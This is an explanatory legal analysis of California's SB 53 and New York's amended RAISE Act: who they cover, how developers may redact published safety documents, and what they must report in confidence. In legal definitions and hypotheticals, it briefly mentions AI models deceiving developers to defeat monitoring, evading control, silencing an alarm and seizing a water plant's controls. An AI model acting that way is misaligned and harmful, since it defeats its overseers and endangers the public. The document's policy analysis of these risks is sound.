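# How California's and New York's frontier AI laws handle national security and defer to federal rules

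## The two state laws and the claim that AI catastrophe is a federal matter

California and New York have each enacted a law focused on the risk that the most powerful AI models could contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both rely mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and notify a state office when any of a few listed dangerous events occurs. Neither law lets state officials decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

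California's and New York's frontier AI laws address dangers that include biological weapons and cyberattacks, which critics say are national security matters and therefore the federal government's responsibility. Both laws make some allowance for this objection. Developers may redact sensitive passages in what they publish, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and a suitable federal rule can substitute for part of the state requirements.

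### How the two laws came to resemble each other

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's SB 53, called SB 1047, in 2024 (Gluck, 2025, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York Legislature had passed its own bill, in a tougher form, on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

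The rewrite changed the character of the New York law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, lists the provisions lawmakers removed: a ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a yearly audit by an independent third party, protections for employees who raise safety concerns, and maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The text they added was largely California's. A 2025 complaint about the RAISE Act may therefore concern provisions that no longer exist. The ban on risky deployments matters most here because it would have let New York decide whether a model could be released at all.

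The rewrite of New York's law also changed which office receives incident reports. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. New York's original text similarly sent reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amended text sends them to a new office (the New York office, from here on) inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Cooley points out that the department already receives cyber-incident reports from the companies it oversees.

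Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. Its act requires the kind of independent audit that New York had just dropped, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). Dunne thinks the three states appear to be coordinating on purpose.

### Who must comply, and with what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, define whom they cover in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further work. A frontier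 developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: a published account of how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | Same |
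| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Before or at deployment | Same |
| Internal-use summary: a confidential summary of risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Large frontier developers | To Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | To the New York office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
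| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | To the New York office within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Urgent notice where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
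| Disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts | Large frontier developers | None | Filed before operating in New York, renewed at least every two years, with a fee |
| Maximum civil penalty for breach | Large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft. Developers set the thresholds and safeguards themselves, and they violate the law if they fail to publish them, misdescribe them or do not follow them. California and New York are therefore enforcing a company's own promises, which is much less than setting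 a national safety standard.

In both states the attorney general enforces the law, and the RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore report an incident but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

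The laws differ in reach. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. California's SB 53 has neither limit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes SB 53 as deliberately written to reach beyond California, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state statutes don't apply outside the state. New York's office also has broad power to add reporting and publication requirements by rule, which Cal OES lacks.

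### The catastrophes the laws have in view

The definition of catastrophic risk, identical in the two statutes, has three parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, whether in building, storing, using or deploying it, will materially contribute to harm. The harm must be large: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, all from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

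- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The laws do not count a drop in a company's share value as property damage. They also exclude information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and lawful activity of the federal government.

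Weapons of mass destruction are plainly a federal responsibility, and the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Energy Department's nuclear security administration all work on them. The FBI also handles cyberattacks, along with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Neither the states nor the federal government has traditionally been responsible for loss of control of an AI system. The nearest federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. State police and prosecutors deal with murder, assault, extortion and theft every day. The critics are therefore right that there is overlap, and on weapons and cyberattacks it is nearly complete, but the definition also covers conduct that nobody would ordinarily call a federal matter.

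Critical safety incidents are the events that a developer must report once they have happened. There are four:

1. Someone without authorization gets into, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and thereby shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

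Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model and nobody was hurt, neither state law would require a report of it as a critical safety incident, though a federal counterintelligence officer would presumably regard it as a disaster. (California's separate protections for whistleblowing employees use a wider definition, which also counts theft of weights that leads to property damage.) The narrow reporting rules keep the states away from much of what federal security agencies would most want to keep to themselves. They also mean that state reports will give little early warning, since only the deception item covers cases where nobody has yet been injured.

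### Three claims inside one objection

In his signing message, Governor Newsom wrote that SB 53 would let California act quickly to protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security" (quoted in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier*, 2025). Since he himself counts national security among the state's purposes, it is fair to ask what role a state should have in it.

The exclusive-competence objection holds that catastrophic AI risk is a national-security matter on which only the federal government may, or should, act. People who make it usually rely on some mixture of three claims, about authority, about secrecy, and about capacity and conflict. These claims are logically separate. Someone could grant that California has the legal right to collect incident reports and still worry that it will leak them, or could trust its officials with secrets but doubt that they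 would know what to do with them. A redaction clause may resolve the worry about secrecy without settling the question of authority.

The fullest argument that this authority is federal is in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025. Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas School of Law, argued that the founders gave the federal government sole responsibility for matters that bear on the country's economic and political stability, and that states do not gain authority over such matters when Congress fails to act. Because advanced AI threatens national security and economic stability, he argued, the regulation of frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government. He gave the example of biological weapons, saying that AI has made them easier for malicious actors to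 create, that defenses have not kept pace, and that state laws must not get in the way of a national response.

Frazier also argued that any state regulating training ends up regulating it for everyone, because models trained to meet different states' requirements will differ and no company can afford 50 separate training runs. He proposed treating the development of frontier models as a national matter and letting each state regulate their use within its borders.

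The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March, takes nearly the same position. It follows a December 2025 executive order against what the administration calls a patchwork of state AI laws. The framework says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and ...". Frazier makes the stronger claim that the Constitution already prevents states from regulating it. The White House is asking Congress to pass a law that would stop them, which is consistent with states being free to regulate until Congress acts. Neither document settles the legal question of whether the Constitution displaces these laws.

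The factual premise of the authority claim has become easier to defend since Frazier testified. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, describes new model releases as "national security events", citing systems that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities in infrastructure previously thought secure. But accepting this premise doesn't require accepting the authority claim. Frazier lists contagions among the emergencies that call for national power, yet states have imposed quarantines throughout their history. The worry about 50 training runs also applies poorly to SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, since neither tells a company how to train its models. It would have applied better to New York's abandoned ban on risky deployments. Frazier testified eleven days before Newsom signed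 SB 53 and was discussing state AI legislation in general.

The secrecy argument is that compulsory disclosure exposes information an enemy could use. The California Legislature accepted that premise in the closing section of SB 53, where it found that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports may hold information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw it. That is only a limited concession, because California's constitution requires such a finding whenever a statute limits public access to official records, and the legislature made it to justify keeping these reports confidential. But the concern is reasonable, and it extends to the documents that developers must publish. A frontier AI framework has to describe how a company protects its unreleased weights, which could help someone planning to steal them. A large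 developer's transparency report has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and if an assessment covered how much a model could help with a pathogen, even the summary may show a would-be attacker which model to try. The confidential reports will also be held by two state offices that are not part of the federal system for handling classified material.

One argument for leaving AI catastrophe to the federal government is that states lack the knowledge to prevent it and will obstruct those who have it. Chris Lehane, Chief Global Affairs Officer at OpenAI, which both laws regulate, made this argument in the name of "harmonization" in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026), an opinion piece that Fox News published on 13 February. He proposed that Washington set one national standard for the most powerful systems while the states look after consumer protection,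 civil rights, and the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. He argued that states acting alone often have to fall back on punishing companies after the harm is done, whereas preventing the gravest risks takes "technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government possesses". He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as evidence that federal testing already works this way.

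Lehane praised California and New York for moving toward alignment with federal policy and called the result a de facto national standard. But his description of states as limited to after-the-fact liability does not match what the two states enacted. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a published framework, a report on each model by the time it is released, and regular summaries of risk inside the company, all meant to come before any harm. Neither law creates liability for causing a catastrophe.

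The argument about classified knowledge is stronger. An official at Cal OES who reads a summary of a company's bioweapons assessment has no obvious way to compare it with what intelligence agencies know about who is trying to build such weapons. But federal agencies may lack the technical expertise to assess the models. In the same March document, the White House recommends that Congress ensure the national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that those agencies plan for the risks in consultation with developers.

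Lehane warned of a confusing patchwork of state requirements, and the White House warned of "fifty discordant" standards. California's and New York's requirements currently differ little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's comparison, finds the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states. A company must report an incident to an office in each state, one within 72 hours and the other within 15 days, so preparing for the shorter deadline also prepares it for the longer one. State requirements could still diverge. New York's office can add requirements by rule, and Illinois already requires an audit that the other two states do not.

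## Redacting the safety documents that developers publish

Section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, lets a developer redact parts of a required frontier AI framework or transparency report before publishing it. Section 1421(5) of New York's General Business Law has nearly the same wording. Both provisions apply only to documents that a company publishes. Reports submitted to the state in confidence follow other rules.

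In the bill that the New York State Senate passed, the permission to redact covers every document published under the same section, including the framework, any revised framework, and the company's stated reason for revising it. Law-firm summaries can make the permission look narrower. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from Wiley, describes it as a right to redact the transparency report.

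### What a developer may remove

A developer may make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Neither statute defines any of these terms.

Companies may redact most often to protect trade secrets, which have little to do with security. California defines a trade secret by statute, roughly as information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to hide. New York has no such statute, so its judges use a definition from case law. In principle, a company could be entitled to redact a sentence under one state's law but not the other's, though it will presumably publish a single document for both.

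The cybersecurity ground for redaction covers only the developer's own systems. Models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). If a model found one in hospital software, its developer could not redact the details on cybersecurity grounds. It would have to rely on public safety or national security instead, which should not be difficult.

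Public safety and national security overlap heavily. Instructions for growing a pathogen endanger both, as does a working method of attacking the power grid. A company can therefore withhold most of what would worry a federal security official by citing only public safety, so a count of the redactions that cite national security would understate how much sensitive material developers withhold.

The last ground, compliance with law, lets a company obey the state law without breaking a federal rule. For example, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, so a developer whose model produced such information during a test could cut it from its report without breaching SB 53. A federal official's informal request for secrecy is not a law, so a company that agreed to it would have to justify the redaction on another ground.

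Under both statutes, a developer "may" redact but does not have to. A company would break neither law by publishing details that a more careful company would have removed, for example to advertise how well its model finds vulnerabilities.

### The note and the five-year record

A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, such as test questions or network diagrams, and "justification" means the reason. The duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", because the description could itself reveal sensitive information. For example, a company that said it had removed the name of the one toxin its filters fail to catch would reveal to attackers that such a toxin exists.

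The wording leaves open whether one general notice at the front of a document is enough or each redaction needs its own explanation. In an extreme case, a company could argue that a secret is too sensitive for it to publish even a note about the redaction.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither statute specifies when the five years begin or who is entitled to see the information during that time.

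### Who decides, and who can object

The company decides what to redact, and it doesn't have to consult or get approval from Cal OES, the New York office or any federal agency. The state can object only after publication, when the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for failing to publish "a compliant document". An unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document noncompliant, since the statute permits only necessary ones.

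Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty. But they have little to redact, because the law requires them to publish only basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

An attorney general who suspects an improper redaction first has to find out what was redacted. New York's original bill would have required developers to give state officials the unredacted protocols on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), another law firm's guide. Lawmakers dropped that requirement when they rewrote the act, and SB 53 never had it.

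Both attorneys general could use their general powers to subpoena records in an investigation, and either could demand documents during a lawsuit. Legislators probably included the five-year rule because they expected this to happen. But a company could resist a subpoena by arguing that the legislature considered a right of access and dropped it, an argument that would have some merit in New York.

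New York's office may be able to restore some of that access by rule, because the act allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule would add little unless the office received a fuller copy than the one on the developer's website. The act does not say that the copy would be unredacted, and a developer would probably contest a rule requiring an unredacted one.

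If a case reached court, the judge would have to decide what "necessary" means. On a strict reading, a redaction is unnecessary if the company could have protected the secret by paraphrasing, such as by giving a test score without the questions. On a looser reading, the redaction only has to reasonably serve the purpose. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and because its main purpose is transparency, this favors the strict reading in California. New York's bill ends without such an instruction.

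The rule against false statements excuses a company whose statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The redaction clause has no such exception, so a company that honestly misjudges whether a redaction is necessary could still violate it, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

National security would be the hardest ground for redaction to litigate. Judges usually defer to the executive branch when it predicts harm to national security, but here the prediction would come from a private company with a commercial interest in keeping the information secret. A state attorney general would argue, probably in state court, that publication would not harm the United States. Neither statute provides for asking a federal agency whether it would, though the Justice Department can give the court the federal government's view in any suit that affects federal interests.

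### A worked example

Suppose a large developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with undergraduate training in biology make a dangerous virus. It hires an outside laboratory, which writes 150 questions about practical steps that textbooks leave out. Virologists answer 40 percent of them correctly, and the model answers 62 percent. The company's framework treats matching the experts as a dangerous capability, so the model has crossed the threshold. The company then adds filters to block such requests and asks the laboratory to try to get past them. The laboratory succeeds twice in 500 attempts, and the company fixes both weaknesses before release.

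The transparency report might treat this material as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Internal assessment | Published version | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and who ran it | Kept | The company used an outside evaluator |
| The 150 questions and the model's answers | Removed | How many there were and their general subject |
| Scores of the model and the experts | Kept | The model does better than specialists on this test |
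| Threshold and the company's response | Kept | The model crossed the line and the company added filters |
| The two methods that defeated the filters | Removed | The filters failed twice in 500 attempts, and the company made repairs |

The accompanying note could read, "We have removed the test questions, the model's answers and two methods of bypassing our filters, because they could help someone make a biological weapon. We rely on public safety and national security." A reader would learn that the model is dangerous without safeguards, that the safeguards are imperfect, and what the company did about it. The reader could not judge whether the questions were hard or whether they tested the steps that actually stop amateurs from making a virus, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

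The company would have a weaker case if it also removed the scores, because the statute specifically requires a large developer to summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The redaction clause does not rule out redacting required items, though, so the company could argue that even the scores would tell an attacker which model to use. A court would have to weigh that argument against the duty to report results, which the redaction would cancel.

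A developer can also avoid the conditions on redaction by writing a thin report from the start instead of drafting a full one and cutting it. The law requires only a summary, so the company could have left out the 150 questions. It would then have redacted nothing, and would not have had to include a note or keep a record for five years.

This is less of a problem for frameworks in New York, where developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics. California requires them to describe how they approach each topic but doesn't mention detail. Ziosi and her co-authors list how detailed a framework should be among the choices California still faces more than a year after SB 53 became law, and that choice will affect how much there is to redact.

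### What developers have done so far

Neither statute requires developers to notify the state when they redact, or requires the state to count redactions. Cal OES will publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents but not on redactions. Anyone who wants to know how often companies have redacted since January 2026, and on what grounds, would have to read the published frameworks and system cards (the long reports that companies issue with new models, which can double as transparency reports). The lack of an official record is not evidence that developers haven't redacted on national-security grounds.

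Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an example of a redacted safety report from before the law. It argues that the company's safeguards are adequate to stop people using its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It opens with a notice that it is redacted and that the internal version has more detail on matters such as proprietary company information, information that could help "threat actors", and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The notice does not mention national security or indicate how many passages or pages the company cut.

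Anthropic wrote that report under its own policy in May 2025, so it did not have to meet SB 53's conditions, but its redactions still help show how those conditions would apply. Proprietary information corresponds roughly to trade secrets, and information useful to threat actors would qualify under public safety or national security. SB 53 has no matching ground for redacting preliminary analyses. A company may have good reason to withhold unfinished work, but under SB 53 it would need another ground for redacting it or would have to leave it out of the draft.

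Anthropic has since adopted an outside check on redaction that neither state requires. It applies to the company's Risk Reports, periodic documents on the danger its models pose. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by the British research institute GovAI, an independent third party will review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judges the second.

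In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has one section on publication and redactions and another on external review.

It is less clear whether the state could enforce any of this. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. If the promise of outside review appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could argue that breaking the promise does not violate the framework that the law requires it to follow. The rule against misleading statements might still apply, since it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

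Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit the requirements of California, New York and Illinois together, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed that state's bill. If other developers also write a single document for all three states, the state with the strictest view of redaction will in effect set the rule for all of them.

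Neither California nor New York requires an independent review of compliance. The Carnegie report was written by outside researchers, but its stated aim is to guide the implementation of laws like SB 53, not to audit the companies. It describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Redaction shows why, since an official who sees only the published version has nothing to check it against. The report is also not fully independent, because two of its authors have since moved to Cal OES and Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

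### Whether redaction answers the worry about secrecy

The redaction clause makes the secrecy argument much weaker for published documents. Neither state requires a company to publish a passage that would endanger national security, as long as the company recognizes the danger.

Developers will sometimes fail to recognize information that they should redact for national security. A developer knows its own model well, but it generally doesn't know which groups are trying to build a weapon or which step they are stuck on. It could publish a sentence that looks harmless but gives such a group the information it needs. A federal reviewer with access to intelligence might catch the sentence, but neither state law gives that reviewer a role.

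But the same thing could happen without any state law. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature noted in its findings, and no federal agency had to approve those either. SB 53 requires publication from companies that would otherwise have published less, and it expressly lets developers withhold sensitive parts, so the additional exposure is probably small.

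Federal officials also have a chance to raise concerns before a report appears. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An official who saw a troubling result during that period could ask the developer to leave it out of the report. Participation is voluntary, and the developer could refuse the request.

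That federal testing is much more secretive than the state laws. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published the framework it uses to evaluate new models. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose whether a company took part.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to summarize how far "third-party evaluators" were involved in its risk assessments. Neither statute defines that term. If it covers a federal testing office, a company would have to disclose the office's involvement, which the federal arrangement leaves optional. The company could redact this if secrecy were necessary, but that need would be hard to defend as a general rule, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that the company submitted its Astra model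 for federal review.

### The danger of withholding too much

Companies also have reasons to redact that are unrelated to security. An unflattering test result can drive customers away, and a detailed account of a company's safeguards may help its competitors. ZwillGen warned developers that excessive redaction could make their disclosures less useful, and advised their legal teams to work out which parts they could safely withhold. That advice presumably covers legal risk too, and a lawyer who worries about leaks and lawsuits will often prefer to cut more.

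Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for having no dedicated regulator and no binding regulatory authority. It rates the law's transparency as only partial because companies will disclose a good deal but nobody has to verify that readers understand it. Excessive redaction would reduce transparency further, and no official is specifically assigned to look for it.

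The main reply is that the states can punish dishonesty. Either attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This would cover a note that gives a false reason for a redaction. It might also cover a report that describes five tests the model passed but redacts a sixth that it failed, since the rest would mislead. But an omission alone is not a statement, and it would be hard to accuse a company of lying if it redacted a whole section and said so. The attorney general would instead have to argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the document therefore did not comply with the law.

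The penalties are also small for the companies concerned. California's maximum per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that can be fined. A company might pay that to keep an important secret, although the publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it more than the fine.

Both statutes list the failures that lead to a penalty, and neither list includes failing to keep the unredacted text for the required five years. A state could argue that a redacted document complies only if its developer has kept the original, but a developer fined for destroying the original would have a reasonable defense.

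*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses internally if no outsider can check, but judges the incentives to do so weak. One reason it gives is that published frameworks and reports form a written record, which regulators can use against a company if its claims later prove incomplete or misleading. This argument is persuasive when the truth comes out, for example after an accident, but less reassuring about a redaction that nobody has cause to question. The paper also suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of the summaries they already send to the states in confidence, so allowing redactions could increase disclosure as well as reduce it.

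Employees are the most likely to notice an improper redaction. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated the act and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority. These staff will often have read the unredacted documents. The rewritten RAISE Act has no such protections, so New York's attorney general is less likely to learn of an improper redaction from an employee.

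A better check would be an outsider who reads the full text and reports on the cuts without revealing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator would write a public report, and the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

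In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had one person spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host similar evaluators. Both promises are voluntary, and the work so far has concerned how the companies control their own AI systems, not whether their published documents comply with state law.

Illinois requires a yearly audit, and an auditor checking compliance properly would have good reason to ask to see what the company had redacted.

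## What developers must report to the state in confidence

California and New York also collect information that developers do not have to publish, through incident reports, internal-use summaries and, in California, disclosures by employees. Developers can redact their published documents to protect national security, but this right does not cover what they send to the state.

### Incident reports and their deadlines

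California and New York ask for the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Neither statute requires developers to report the model's name, the cause of the incident or the steps taken to prevent another. Developers will disclose some of this when they explain why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. The state offices could probably add questions, since the four items are only the minimum the reporting channel must include. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but doesn't have to, so the official record could contain only what the company knew in the first few days. New York's office could fix this by rule, because the RAISE Act lists "post-critical safety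 incident information" among the things the office may consider requiring.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Each office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. California also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, but New York's act does not mention such reports.

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The starting point may matter as much as the length. Suppose a model takes over the controls of a water plant on 1 March and people fall ill. The developer hears of this the same day but takes until 20 March to confirm that the model acted on its own. New York's 72 hours would probably run from 1 March, so the report would be due on 4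 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, so its report would be due on 4 April. The state would answer that the company discovered the incident on 1 March and merely finished investigating it later. SB 53 does not settle which date counts.

New York's wording is also unclear because it joins the two starting points for its reporting deadline with "or" and does not specify which one governs. Presumably the earlier one does, since a company could otherwise delay its report by putting off a formal determination.

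If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an authority suited to the nature of the incident within 24 hours. This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and neither state limits the choice to its own agencies. If the danger were a biological weapon, the FBI would be an obvious choice, and telling the FBI would meet the 24-hour duty without any report to the state.

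A company that gives the urgent notice probably still has to file the ordinary report afterwards. It could argue that the notice replaces the report, because both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the urgent one. But the state offices would then get no reports of the most dangerous incidents, which the legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

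Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, so an internal-use summary may describe capabilities that nobody outside the company knows about. That probably makes it the most sensitive document that either law requires.

Summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule, and neither statute specifies what they must contain.

Developers must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would arguably have nothing to send. It could not avoid assessments indefinitely, because it must follow its published framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides how often it assesses these risks and how much the state learns.

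A hypothetical summary might state that the company assessed one unreleased model between April and June, that the model found exploitable flaws in industrial control software in 9 of 20 tests, and that the company then restricted it to 40 employees. Even if the summary didn't identify the software or the flaws, a foreign intelligence service would want to know which company has such a model and how few people it would need to bribe or impersonate to reach it.

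### No right to redact what goes to the state

The right to redact applies "when a frontier developer publishes documents", and a confidential report to a state office is not published. Neither law expressly lets a developer withhold national-security information from an incident report or an internal-use summary.

The placement of the clauses supports this reading. In both states, the duty to report incidents is in a different section from the right to redact, which applies only to documents published under its own section. New York also puts internal-use summaries in the reporting section, so the right to redact doesn't cover them, both because they are in a different section and because they are not published. The question is slightly closer in California, where the duty to send the summaries is in the same section as the redaction clause. But the California Legislature used "transmit"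 for the summaries and "publish" for the framework and the transparency report, and its penalty clause covers documents that a developer must publish or transmit. Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings.

The gap may be deliberate. Published documents need redaction because anyone can read them, and the legislatures addressed the same danger in confidential reports by limiting who may read them. The developer must then trust a state office with the full account. A critic who doubts that the office can keep a secret will find this less reassuring than the rule for published documents, which lets the company remove the secret itself.

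A developer with sensitive results can still rely on the state asking for very little and on federal law overriding state law when the two conflict. How much each helps depends on the kind of information.

Suppose a federal agency tests a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons in a classified facility and shares the results with a few company employees who hold security clearances. Those results might belong in the company's next internal-use summary, but federal law forbids the employees to give them to anyone the government has not authorized. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, that prohibition prevails over a state reporting duty. SB 53 also expressly yields to federal law that preempts it. The RAISE Act has no such provision, but the Supremacy Clause produces the same result.

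Some state officials hold federal clearances, but they may receive classified information only if they need that particular information and it travels through a channel approved for classified material. A web portal that the public can use is not an approved channel.

Federal secrecy law protects only the classified information about an event. A company could leave classified test results out of its summary but would still have to submit the rest to the state. If the same model later helped someone injure 60 people, the injuries would not be classified and the company would have to report them.

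The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as restricted from the moment someone creates it, and no comparable rule covers biology. The government reads the Act as applying even if no government employee was involved. A company whose model produced a workable design element could therefore have to withhold it from the state even though no agency had classified it.

**Export-controlled results.** Federal export rules restrict sending certain technical information abroad or releasing it to foreign nationals inside the United States. Sending a report to an office in Sacramento or New York is not an export, but the rules could matter if an official reading it were a foreign national or if the state stored it on a server overseas. A company therefore has good reason to ask how the office will handle the report, but usually not to withhold it.

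**Sensitive results that no federal rule covers** are probably the largest group. If a company's own biologists find that a model can help an amateur with a dangerous step in growing a pathogen, the finding will usually be neither classified nor subject to export controls. A belief that sharing the finding would endanger the country does not give the company a legal right to omit it from its report to the state.

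Here the company has to rely on brevity. American lawyers know the phrase "short and plain statement" from the federal rules for civil complaints, where it means enough for the other side to know what the case is about, without the evidence. A report of a poisoning could give the date and the number of people hurt, and could state that the attacker had expert-level help from the model and that the model was already publicly available. It would not need to include the instructions. For most fatal incidents, the report would add little to what was already in the news.

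Brevity works less well for incidents in which a model deceives its developer, because the developer must explain why it thinks the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That is hard to do without indicating which safeguard failed. For example, a reader who learned that a model had found a way to silence a particular alarm would also learn something about how to get past the company's defenses.

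The ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond published documents, so a summary that left out a failed test could break it. The summary might also fail to count as a compliant document. A company can therefore safely shorten the details of a finding, but omitting the finding itself would be risky.

Developers that redact a public report must include a note and keep a record for five years. The laws require neither for a thin confidential summary, so the state office could have less warning that something is missing than a reader of the company's website.

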